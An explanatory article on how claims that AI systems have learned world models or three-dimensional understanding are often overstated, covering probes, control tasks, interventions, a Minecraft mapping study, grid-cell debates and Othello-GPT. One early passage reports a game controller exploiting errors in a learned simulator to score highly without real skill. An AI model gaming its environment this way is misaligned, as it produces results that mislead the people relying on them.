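# Overstated claims that AI systems have learned three-dimensional understanding or a world model

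## What the claims say and what kinds of evidence can support them

A world model is an AI system's internal model of how an environment is arranged and how it changes. The environment may be a board game, a simulated room, a video game or the physical world. Between 2022 and 2026, universities, companies and journalists announced several times that an AI system had built such a model by itself or had come to understand three-dimensional space. Most of the experiments behind these announcements are sound, but they usually measured something narrower than the announcements described. The difference is hard to notice without some knowledge of how researchers study the inside of a neural network.

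A typical headline, from MIT News in August 2024, is *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the experiment used a small model trained on programs for a simulated robot. In July 2024, Caltech's *Neural Network Learns to Build Maps Using Minecraft* announced the "first time a neural network has been shown to create its own map". OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced the video generator Sora. Other headlines deny such understanding, such as MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*. These titles concern different environments and different ideas of what a model of the world is.

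### Three senses of "world model"

The oldest sense comes from psychology. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it before acting. Craik required the model to work like its object in the relevant respects, but not to look like it. For example, Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it adds up oscillations to give the right water level at each moment.

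Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a world model for video games. One network compressed each frame into a short list of numbers. A second network predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action, and a very small controller chose the action. In a car-racing game where an average score of 900 counts as solving the game, the controller averaged 632 when it had only the compressed frame and 906 when it also had the predictor's internal numbers. In a game about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's imitation of the game and then moved it to the real one.

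In the fireball experiment, the controller also found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing at all. When Ha and Schmidhuber set the imitation's randomness very low, the controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. With much more randomness, it survived 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. A high score in a learned simulator can therefore come from exploiting the simulator's errors.

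People who study language models and other predictors use the term "world model" differently. They train a network only to predict the next item in a sequence. Then they examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, for signs of the state of the environment behind the sequence at a given moment, such as the pieces on a board. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A world model in this sense need not simulate anything or be used for planning. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define only this internal sense and note that a system like Ha and Schmidhuber's does not necessarily contain a world model under their definition.

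Companies also sell products as world models. On its web page *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind calls the system its "most realistic and interactive world model yet". It generates a scene from a prompt and lets the user move around in it for a few minutes. The headline of The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* (October 2026) describes a model that can simulate humans, physics and sound. *Solaris* (2026), which presents a multiplayer Minecraft generator, uses the more modest label "video world models" because work on such systems typically does not focus on abstract representations or planning.

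The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, counted six kinds of object that now carry the name. They distinguish a broad reading, any model that predicts or generates future states of the world, from a narrow one, a model that can tell an agent what its actions would lead to. In symbols, a broad-sense model may get by with

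P(what comes next | history)

while the narrow sense requires

P(what comes next | history, do(action)),

where "do" means that someone sets the action from outside, whether or not it is the usual one. A generator trained on recordings of careful drivers could produce excellent traffic scenes and still go wrong about what follows when a car fails to brake. Yu and colleagues speak of "claim/evidence mismatch" when a paper tests its model in the broad sense and advertises it in the narrow one. They have no quarrel with judging a video generator by its videos, if video is what it is for.

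*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) follows the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in classifying world models by function: a renderer produces what a camera would see, a simulator predicts how the state changes under different actions, and a planner chooses among the results. One system can combine these functions, but evidence that it renders well does not show that it can simulate or plan.

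### What "three-dimensional understanding" can mean

This phrase covers at least five abilities, and a photograph of a kitchen is enough to tell them apart.

Depth estimation means working out how far each point in a picture is from the camera, either in metres or only in order (the chair is nearer than the wall). Pictures contain many cues to the order. For example, near things tend to sit lower in the frame and to overlap far things, so a system can get much of the order right without any model of the room.

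Agreement between views, also called three-dimensional consistency, means that different pictures of the scene fit a single spatial layout. If the camera circles the table, the chair has to stay where it was. OpenAI wrote that in Sora's videos, people and scene elements "move consistently through three-dimensional space" as the camera moves. Physical accuracy is a separate property, which means that events match what would really happen. A video of a chair hanging in mid-air can be consistent from every angle and still be physically inaccurate.

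Object permanence requires consistency over time. If someone walks in front of the chair, the chair should still be there afterwards. OpenAI reported that Sora's videos often, but not always, met this requirement, and Google DeepMind lists drifting object permanence among the limitations of Genie 4.

Metric layout means actual sizes and distances, such as a table being 1.4 metres long and two metres from the door. A robot needs these measurements. Depth order does not provide them, because a kitchen and a doll's-house copy of it can have the same depth order.

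Reasoning about unseen sides is the most demanding of the five. It includes working out what the back of a chair looks like, or whether a person in the doorway could see the cup behind a box. A system may fill in such details from what such objects usually look like, without keeping any record of the particular room. In a 2026 overview of world models, Mint gave the example of a generated shop in which the neighbouring aisle does not exist for the model until the user walks into it.

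### Probes and their controls

Much of the evidence for internal world models comes from probes. A probe is a small separate model that predicts some fact about the state from a network's activations. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the trained network on many inputs and record its activations *h* at a chosen layer. From here on the network itself does not change.
2. Record the true state *z* for each input from an independent source, such as the memory of the game that produced the picture.
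3. Set aside part of the pairs (*h*, *z*) as held-out data.
4. On the remaining pairs, fit a function *g* so that *g*(*h*) comes as close as possible to *z*. In symbols, choose the *g* that minimises Σ *L*(*g*(*hᵢ*), *zᵢ*), where *L* measures the error on example *i*.
5. Score *g* on the held-out data.

The score is usually accuracy for categories and often R² for quantities, where R² = 1 − Σ(*zᵢ* − *g*(*hᵢ*))² / Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² and *z̄* is the average state. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

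A linear probe, *g*(*h*) = *Wh* + *b*, multiplies the activations *h* by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, for instance *g*(*h*) = *W₂*σ(*W₁h* + *b₁*) + *b₂*, where σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

A good score on held-out data means that the information is decodable: a probe can recover it, whether or not the network uses it. What else the score shows depends on *g*. Hewitt and Liang (2019) observed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations still contain everything that was in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. The network may have only passed the input along. Charles Jin, who led the MIT robot experiment, compared the probe in MIT News to a forensics analyst who has to find the robot's movements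 in a pile of data. If the pile holds only the raw instructions, a clever analyst can follow them and work out the movements without the network's help.

This is the main argument for linear probes, which cannot carry out a long calculation of their own. But a network may store a fact in a form that no linear function recovers, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the fact is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researchers looked. Claims that a network has no model of something can therefore be overstated too.

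Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check on the probe. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 possible labels at random and kept it fixed, so that the same word always had the same meaningless label. Grammar is no help with this. A probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

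selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the nonlinear one could memorise almost as well as it could tag. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6 and the real-task score by only 0.1. The ranking of layers also depended on the measure, since ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

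The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still teaches this formula and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution. A probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on a random control task, which made it look unselective, but other tests in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that the activations don't help a probe learn random labels. If the activations make it easy to tell words apart, they do help with random labels, so the control score no longer measures the probe alone.

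Shuffled labels are a cruder control, in which the researcher pairs each set of activations with the state that belongs to some other input. This control is easy to beat on held-out data, because shuffled labels follow no rule and even a powerful probe trained on them does no better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used it on Parity, a task with two equally likely answers. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored 99.97% or more. Such a gap rules out lucky guessing and some mistakes in handling the data, but it does not show whether the network computed the answer or merely preserved the input from which the probe computed it.

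Researchers can use two further baselines to help determine what the network contributed. They can fit the same probe to the raw input, such as the pixels, and to an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights transform the input without destroying all the information in it, so a probe can perform well even on an untrained network. Only the amount by which the probe performs better on the trained network can be attributed to training.

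### Interventions, and a definition built from these tests

These comparisons don't show whether the network uses the information, because its later layers may ignore it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. If it does, that is evidence that the network uses the information to produce its output. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text.

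A large enough change to the activations will alter the output of most networks, so a convincing intervention has to produce the particular effect that the claim predicts, and do so better than a random change of the same size. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe*, removing a single direction from the activations "is not a necessity test". The same information may survive in other directions.

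Li and colleagues combine probing and intervention into a definition of the internal kind of world model. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *w* is a real living room; a camera turns it into an input *x*; the network turns *x* into activations *h*, and from these it computes commands to the motors. The candidate world model is a simplified state *z*, the robot's position on a floor plan. The basic requirement is that

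*g*(*h*) = *z* = φ(*w*),

at least approximately, where φ is the rule that reduces the living room to the floor plan. Both *g* and φ have to be simple. For *g* that often means linear, and for φ it can mean that a person is able to understand the rule.

Many trivial cases would pass this test, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function gets *z* from the input *x*. It is "emergent" only if no equally simple function gets *z* from the output, since a network trained to report positions can hardly avoid representing them. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, as the sentiment unit did. It may also be "local", meaning valid for only some situations, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have local world models at most.

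The "learned" condition is stricter than it looks, because a series of partial views can contain the hidden state before any network has processed it. Li and colleagues point to a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems whose state takes *n* numbers to describe. Under mild conditions, windows of 2*n* + 1 successive observations of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the form of the full dynamics.

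By design, the definition does not cover the effects of actions, so a network could meet every condition and be useless for planning. It also leaves out performance, because a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe, and Li and colleagues see no use in calling that a model of the game.

### A ladder of claims

The claims in announcements of this kind can be put in order of strength.

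| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Something in the network varies with a fact about the environment, in the data examined | Whether the relation holds in fresh data |
| Decodable | A probe recovers the fact from the activations on held-out data | Whether the input or an untrained network would do as well, and whether the network uses the fact |
| Causally used | An intervention changes the output as the claim predicts, and does so better than a random change of equal size | Whether this holds beyond the inputs tested |
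| Reliable in new situations | Performance holds up in an out-of-distribution test, on situations that differ systematically from the training data | How the system does it, and where it would fail |
| Understood | No agreed test | |

The rungs are ordered for convenience, and a system does not have to reach them in sequence. The decodable and causally used rungs concern what happens inside a network, while reliability concerns its behavior, so a system can be shown to be reliable before anyone has looked inside it. Yu and colleagues give a similar warning about their own eight-level ladder for world models in robotics, whose levels measure several different things.

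The strongest claim, that a system understands, is different in kind from the others. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan said of work on this problem that "even defining what understanding means was a challenge." Li and colleagues would drop the word because they think asking whether a network "understands" its input is likely to cause misunderstandings. A headline writer who says that a system understands, or that it doesn't, is claiming more than a probe or an intervention can establish.

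### An example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers train a network to predict the next frame in two-dimensional video games with no perspective. They show it photographs of rooms for which a laser scanner has recorded the true distances. A linear probe uses the network's activations to classify each small patch of a photograph as nearer or farther than the median distance in that photograph. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. All the figures here are invented.

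| What the probe receives | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Activations of the trained network | 78% |
| Activations of an untrained network | 74% |
| Raw pixels of the patch and its position in the frame | 71% |
| Activations of the trained network, with shuffled labels | 50% |

The comparison with shuffled labels, 78% against 50%, supports the claim that depth can be decoded from the activations. The raw pixels account for 21 of those 28 points, so most of the information was already available in the photographs. The untrained network accounts for 24, which leaves four points for training on flat games to explain. Those four points are weak support for the claim, which a press office might make, that an AI trained on flat games has discovered the third dimension. Even that margin would be thin if untrained networks with different random weights ranged from 71% to 77%. The gain may also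 have a simpler explanation, since practice on any kind of picture may improve a network's response to edges and textures, and distant surfaces have finer texture.

So far, the result shows only that a probe can decode distance from the network's activations. To test for causal use, the researchers would push the activations of one patch in the direction that the probe reads as "nearer" and look at the next frame the network predicts. A nearer object should shift more when the camera moves sideways. If the predicted frame showed this larger shift in 12% of trials, and in 11% after random pushes of the same size, the experiment would not support a claim of causal use.

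Researchers could also turn the photographs upside down to test whether the probe's result holds in a new situation. If accuracy fell from 78% to 41%, which is worse than guessing, the probe had been relying on a shortcut, a way to score well without the ability being tested. In this case, it would have been assuming that patches low in the photograph are near. If accuracy held up, that would show only that the depth signal survives this one change. Finding out whether the network itself is reliable in new situations would require testing its own predictions.

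Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran comparisons of this type on two learned simulators of two-dimensional Atari games. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, a linear probe on the simulator IRIS recovered the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9994 and the score with 1.0000. Raw pixels gave 0.9989 and 0.9998, which makes the IRIS results less impressive. The gap was much larger for the ball's horizontal position, where the IRIS probe reached 0.85, against −1.31 from raw pixels and −1.21 from an untrained model. Values that far below zero suggest that the baseline probes overfitted their training data, so the true gap may be smaller. Most of the 0.85 also came from the part of IRIS that compresses single images, which reached 0.83 before the part that predicts the future ran.

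Zhang then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and found that the predictions changed more as the push grew, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position. Zhang took this as confirmation that the simulator uses the information. But Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way, and did not compare the results with random pushes. The ball's position can therefore be decoded from IRIS, but whether IRIS uses it to make predictions has yet to be shown.

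## A network said to be the first to draw its own map, in Minecraft

In July 2024, Caltech announced a network that predicts what a Minecraft player will see next. Caltech wrote that neural networks "cannot build maps out of nothing", but that this one held a map of the game's landscape, and that the ability could eventually help networks solve complex problems as people do. In *Neural network learns to make maps with Minecraft*, on the website Tom's Hardware, Harper wrote that the project demonstrated "genuine spatial awareness", which was still missing from Sora's videos, with their impossible architecture.

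The research supports a narrower claim. In *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, Gornet and Thomson (2023) trained a network only on pictures and found that its activations contained information about where the pictures were taken.

### How the experiment worked

The environment was a Minecraft landscape of 40 by 65 lattice units with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. A program picked random destinations and moved a simulated player between them along routes from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The network received a sequence of recent images from the player's viewpoint, but never the player's position, and had to predict the next image. One part of the network compressed each image, a second combined the compressed images using self-attention, and a third generated the predicted image.

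Gornet and Thomson's argument for expecting a map starts from probability. Leaving out the direction of the player's gaze, the formula for the best prediction splits into three factors:

P(next image | past images) = ∫ P(path | past images) × P(next position | path) × P(next image | next position)

The integral runs over all possible paths and next positions. The first factor covers where the player has been, the second where the player will be next, and the third what the player will see there. A network that worked through these steps would contain a map of the landscape, but the formula doesn't show that a network has to work this way. Gornet and Thomson nevertheless write that it "must learn an internal coordinate system". At 20 images per second, the next image is mostly the last one shifted a little, so a network could predict it fairly well by shifting pixels.

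They therefore looked inside. They trained a second network, a nonlinear probe, to predict the player's position from the first network's activations. Its average error was 5.04 units. For scale, consider a probe that ignores the activations and always guesses the middle of the landscape. If the player is equally likely to be anywhere, its average error is

(1/2600) ∬ √(x² + y²) dx dy ≈ 20.4 units,

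with x running from −20 to 20 and y from −32.5 to 32.5. In practice it would do somewhat better, because shortest paths between random points tend to cross the middle.

| Source of the position estimate | Mean error (units) | 80% of errors are below (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the middle (calculated) | about 20.4 | about 28.5 |
| Activations of an autoencoder | – | 13.1 |
| Activations of the predictive network | 5.04 | 7.3 |
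| True position plus random noise (standard deviation 4) | 4.98 | 7.12 |

The paper's main comparison is the autoencoder, which has a similar design to the predictive network but compresses and rebuilds a single image. The 80% mark is 28.5 for a blind guess, 13.1 for the autoencoder and 7.3 for the predictive network, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement is available from single images.

Gornet and Thomson also tested whether activations are further apart when the player's positions are. They took pairs of moments within 100 time points of each other on the same path and calculated how much information the distance between activations gives about the physical distance. The predictive network scored 0.627 bits and the autoencoder 0.227 bits. True positions blurred by noise of two units scored 0.911 bits.

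In these comparisons, the predictive network was trained on a different task from the autoencoder and also received several images instead of one. Gornet and Thomson credit the task, but their supplementary tests suggest that the extra images mattered at least as much. The network's position error was close to the autoencoder's when it received only one past image, whereas with ten, 80% of errors were below 7.3 units. The error was again about as high as the autoencoder's when they read the position from the stage before self-attention, where the images are still separate.

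The extra images may also inflate the distance result. Two moments close together in time share many of their recent images, so the network's activations at those moments should be similar even if it has learned nothing about space. Gornet and Thomson do not report comparing the network with an untrained copy given the same sequences of images.

The press coverage added a mistake. The mean-squared error between the predicted and real images was 0.094, but Harper reported it as "0.094%", which suggests a nearly perfect prediction. A mean-squared error is an average of squared differences between pixel values, not a percentage. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, then 0.094 would correspond to a typical error of √0.094 ≈ 0.31, almost a third of the range.

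### The two red rooms

Distant places can look alike, as two patches of forest in the landscape did. To test this properly, Gornet and Thomson built a circular corridor of five rooms, colored red, green, red, blue and yellow in clockwise order, and trained a new predictive network and a new autoencoder there. The two red rooms look identical. The probe placed images from one red room in the other when it used the autoencoder's activations, and its mean error was 5.004 units, compared with 0.071 for the predictive network. Distances between activations also correlated much more strongly with distances in the corridor for the predictive network (0.827) than for the autoencoder (0.288).

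This is the best result in the paper, but its meaning depends on why the autoencoder failed. Gornet and Thomson prove that it had to fail. Let *f* give the image at each position, and suppose two different positions *x₁* and *x₂* have the same image, so *f*(*x₁*) = *f*(*x₂*). Then *d*(*f*(*x₁*)) = *d*(*f*(*x₂*)) for any decoder *d*, so the decoder gives the same answer for both positions and is wrong about at least one.

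The proof applies to every system that works from one image at a time, however well trained, but not to systems that remember earlier images. A player walking clockwise sees yellow before one red room and green before the other, so a system could distinguish the two rooms by keeping a simple record of the recent past. Gornet and Thomson conclude that predictive coding is necessary for recovering the map of such a place, but their proof supports only the claim that some memory is necessary.

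### Was it the first, and did it navigate?

Gornet and Thomson themselves cite earlier work. In 2018, Cueva and Wei and, separately, Banino and colleagues trained networks to track position and found units with regular spatial patterns like those of certain brain cells. In a note, Gornet and Thomson say that units responding to particular places are common in simpler navigation networks, and they cite examples from 2007. They distinguish their own work by its input, since the earlier systems they discuss had access to coordinates or started with ready-made place units. This claim to novelty is reasonable, but it is much narrower than Caltech's "first time".

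Caltech also wrote that the team saw representations of objects stored in relation to one another. The probe recovered the position of the player's viewpoint. No experiment read out the location of the cave or the bridge, although Gornet and Thomson define a spatial map as including the locations of landmarks.

The network did not navigate either. Gornet and Thomson base their discussion of navigation on 128 units, which they compare to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. They counted a unit as active when its value was in the top tenth of its own values, and found that most units were active in one compact region. After Gornet and Thomson removed the trees and replanted them at random, these regions stayed largely the same, with an overlap of 0.828 (1 means identical). A linear probe compared the active units at two places and estimated the direction from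 one to the other with an average error of 30.6 degrees (random guessing would give 90) and the distance with an average error of 7.89 units of distance.

From this they conclude that the network "could perform vector navigation", which means heading straight for a goal. But A*, a search algorithm that works from a complete map, chose every route for the network. They also didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses position information, so the evidence shows only that position can be decoded from the activations.

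Wijmans, Savva and colleagues had gone further on this point in 2023, the year before Caltech's announcement. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, they trained blind simulated robots to reach a goal in digital copies of real houses. The robots received the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start, and they could infer a wall only when a step failed to move them. In houses not used in training, they reached the goal in 95.1% of trials. Their routes scored 62.9% on a measure of efficiency where the shortest path scores 100% and a failed trip scores zero. Robots without memory almost never reached the goal.

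Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to draw the floor plan near the robot's route from the final contents of the robot's memory. The drawn and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average. They also sent an untrained network along the same routes, and the plans drawn from its memory had an overlap of 12.5%, so training added 20 points. There is no such figure for the Minecraft network.

Next they copied the memory into a second robot, which had trained with such transplants, at the start of the same trip. Its routes scored 85.0%. The rise from 62.9% overstates the memory's effect, because robots given an empty memory or one from an untrained network scored only about 13 points lower. Part of the remaining gain comes from leaving out the 5% of trips that the first robot failed to complete. Still, 13 points is a clear effect on behavior. The second robot also cut across floor that the first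 had never visited, and the same memory helped equally on the way back.

Wijmans and colleagues put "maps" in their title but define the word in a footnote as a spatial representation that enables behavior such as taking shortcuts. In an appendix, they state that their results do not fully meet O'Keefe and Nadel's (1978) stricter definition of a "cognitive map", which requires reaching a goal from any starting point without being told that starting point.

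They also repeated the floor-plan decoding with a robot that had a depth camera, and this test went less well. The untrained network did slightly better than the trained one on the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%) but worse on accuracy averaged over free and blocked space (53.1% against 61.8%). They found no convincing evidence either way. An untrained network can evidently rival a trained one when the input is rich, and the Minecraft network had rich input too.

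### Place-like units in networks trained on photographs

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love looked for spatial information in several networks built to recognise objects in photographs, not to represent space. They showed the networks 6,936 views of a virtual laboratory, covering 24 directions at each of 289 positions on a 17 by 17 grid. Linear probes fitted on as few as 30% of the positions could then estimate location, heading and distance to the nearest wall at positions they had not seen, with errors well below those of random guessing or of always guessing the middle.

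The probes also beat these baselines on untrained networks. Training improved the result for one network, VGG-16, but much of the spatial information was already there before training.

Many units also met neuroscientists' criteria for place cells, head-direction cells (which respond to the direction an animal is facing) and border cells (which respond near walls). Luo, Mok and Love removed the units most like place cells and fitted the probes again. The errors barely changed, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. A unit that looks like a place cell may therefore be no more useful for finding the position than other units.

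*eLife* published the paper with three critical reviews. One reviewer called the results over-interpreted and suspected that the room was a special case, because the distinctive patterns on its walls might reveal the position. The grid also covered only a small square in the middle of the laboratory. Another reviewer objected that finding position in many weakly tuned units is unsurprising, and that linear decoding does not test spatial cognition. That reviewer added that a null hypothesis must be compared numerically with recordings from real brains before it can count against place cells. In their reply, Luo, Mok and Love described the work as a cautionary tale and a null model, said that linear decoding is standard practice in neuroscience, and promised tests in other environments.

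Most of these objections concern the inference from artificial networks to animals, so they do little to defend a claim about artificial networks. The remark about decoding from many units applies equally to the Minecraft study. One reviewer also mentioned a 2007 model by Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott as an earlier study that used vision to investigate spatial cognition, which slightly further weakens Caltech's "first time" claim.

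The red rooms address part of this challenge. The object-recognition networks processed each view separately, so by Gornet and Thomson's proof they could not have told two identical rooms apart. The Minecraft network succeeded in the corridor, so its activations must preserve more than the appearance of the current view. This result doesn't show whether an untrained network with access to the same earlier images would also succeed. In the open landscape, where most views differ, the appearance of the current view may still explain a good part of the result.

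### What the dispute over grid cells adds

Researchers have argued for years about what it proves when units in a neural network resemble brain cells. The longest argument concerns grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points in a triangular lattice as an animal moves around. Experiments link these cells to path integration, or tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Banino and colleagues reported in 2018 that grid-like patterns emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, made a similar claim for networks whose units cannot have negative activity.

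In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. They counted a network as able to track its position, or path integrate, if its error stayed below 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. They counted it as having grid cells if just one unit had a high enough grid score. Most networks learned to track position, but few met the grid-cell criterion.

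What mattered was the form in which the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did those that reported through artificial place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. Grids appeared when the response had a particular kind of dip around the central bump. A basic version of this shape is the difference between a narrow and a wide bell curve:

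*f*(Δ*x*) = α_E exp(−Δ*x*² / 2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−Δ*x*² / 2σ_I²)

Here Δ*x* is the distance from the centre, the α's set the heights of the two curves and the σ's their widths. Any such shape is a mixture of waves. In a single bell curve the strongest component is the flat one, which has no spacing at all. With a suitable dip, the strongest component has a frequency *k*\* above zero, given by

*k*\*² = 2 / (σ_E² − σ_I²) × ln(α_E σ_E³ / α_I σ_I³).

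The answers the network learns to give then already contain a preferred spacing, and the researcher chooses every quantity on the right. In the trained networks, grid spacing grew with the width of the bump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial place cells varied sizes and several bumps each, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

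Sorscher's group replied that their theory had already predicted which targets produce grids. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argued that this supported their own point, because a theory about targets is not a theory about path integration. They noted that networks trained on the same targets can develop grids without any information about movement. They also examined newer code from Sorscher's group, which produced square lattices from simple bell-shaped targets and switched off half of the relevant units at random during training. When they reduced this proportion, the lattices disappeared and position tracking did not get worse.

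*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a vision network without memory. In a network with memory, whether these units appeared depended mainly on the learning rate and on a limit to the size of each training update.

The criticism can also be overstated. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, reviewed the dispute and called the need for finely tuned settings "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use those settings. They consider it more serious that real place cells fit the dipped shape less well than the simple one. They also conclude that networks learn grid cells robustly if they must track position and encode it accurately under biological limits such as low, nonnegative activity. But in some of these networks, other units track position, and the network can work without its grid cells.

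The place-like units in Minecraft also depended partly on the network's design. Gornet and Thomson tried a version that narrowed in the middle and one that widened. The two predicted images about equally well, and the place-like regions described in the paper come from the wider one. The size of those regions depends partly on the rule for calling a unit active. A unit that counts as active for the top tenth of its values will be active in about a tenth of the landscape if the player visits all parts equally, and the average region covered 9.79%. Gornet and Thomson acknowledge in a note that such units could be an artefact of simplified inputs or coordinates.

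## A game-playing network and the claim that language models understand the world

The Minecraft experiment only involved decoding. In experiments on Othello-GPT, the small network trained only on lists of Othello moves, researchers also changed the board position represented inside the network, and its moves changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls Othello-GPT the best-known evidence for a world model inside a language model.

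Some of the largest public conclusions also rest on this work. In the letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, called it "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and expressed "little doubt" that models trained on human text build them too. Ng acknowledges that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding and claims only that LLMs understand the world "to some extent". The letter also cites other evidence, such as chatbots following instructions in languages in which they hadn't been tuned to do so.

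Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* opened with tests suggesting that AI systems develop "internal models of the real world, much as our own brain does". It introduced Othello-GPT as an example of systems that "sometimes seem to achieve genuine understanding". Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves, not good ones, but the article said that it became a nearly perfect player.

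### What the network learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

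Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-type network on such lists. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a learned world model described earlier.) Each of the 60 playable squares was a word with no stated meaning, and the network was given no information that there was a board or that C4 lies next to B4. One version was trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for testing. Another was trained on 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

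They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Top choice is an illegal move | Linear probe errors, best layer | Nonlinear probe errors, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

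Memorising games cannot explain the 0.01% error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network on data that excluded every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

The first row of the table, for the untrained network, is the control that the Minecraft study lacked. On that network, a nonlinear probe was barely better than a linear one, but on the network trained on random games it cut the error rate from 20.4% to 1.7%. Training had therefore made the board much easier to recover from the activations, so the nonlinear probe's accuracy was not due to the probe alone.

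### Changing the board inside the network

To test for causal use, Li and colleagues picked one square at a time, for example a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read a black disc there. They did this in small steps:

*x′* = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*

Here *x* is the activations, *p* is the probe, *B′* is the board with the one changed square, *L* is the error between the probe's output and *B′*, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use unedited information and would otherwise partly restore the original disc.

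For an edited board with *N* legal moves, the researchers took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The average over 1,000 tests was 0.12 errors. Without the edit, the network's moves averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the changed board. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 amounts to about one wrong move in every 17 edits.

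Another 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can produce and that therefore could not have appeared in the network's training data. The edits worked even better on these boards, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. A random change to the activations would be very unlikely to produce the correct list of legal moves for a board that differs in one chosen square, though it might well disturb the predictions.

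### "Mine" and "theirs"

The failure of the linear probes still left room for doubt. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls being unimpressed by the original result because a powerful nonlinear probe might have computed the board state on its own. The comparison with an untrained network only partly addresses this objection, since a trained network might pass along the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

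In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that the researchers had trained their probes to predict the wrong labels. The network plays both sides, and its activations represent a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

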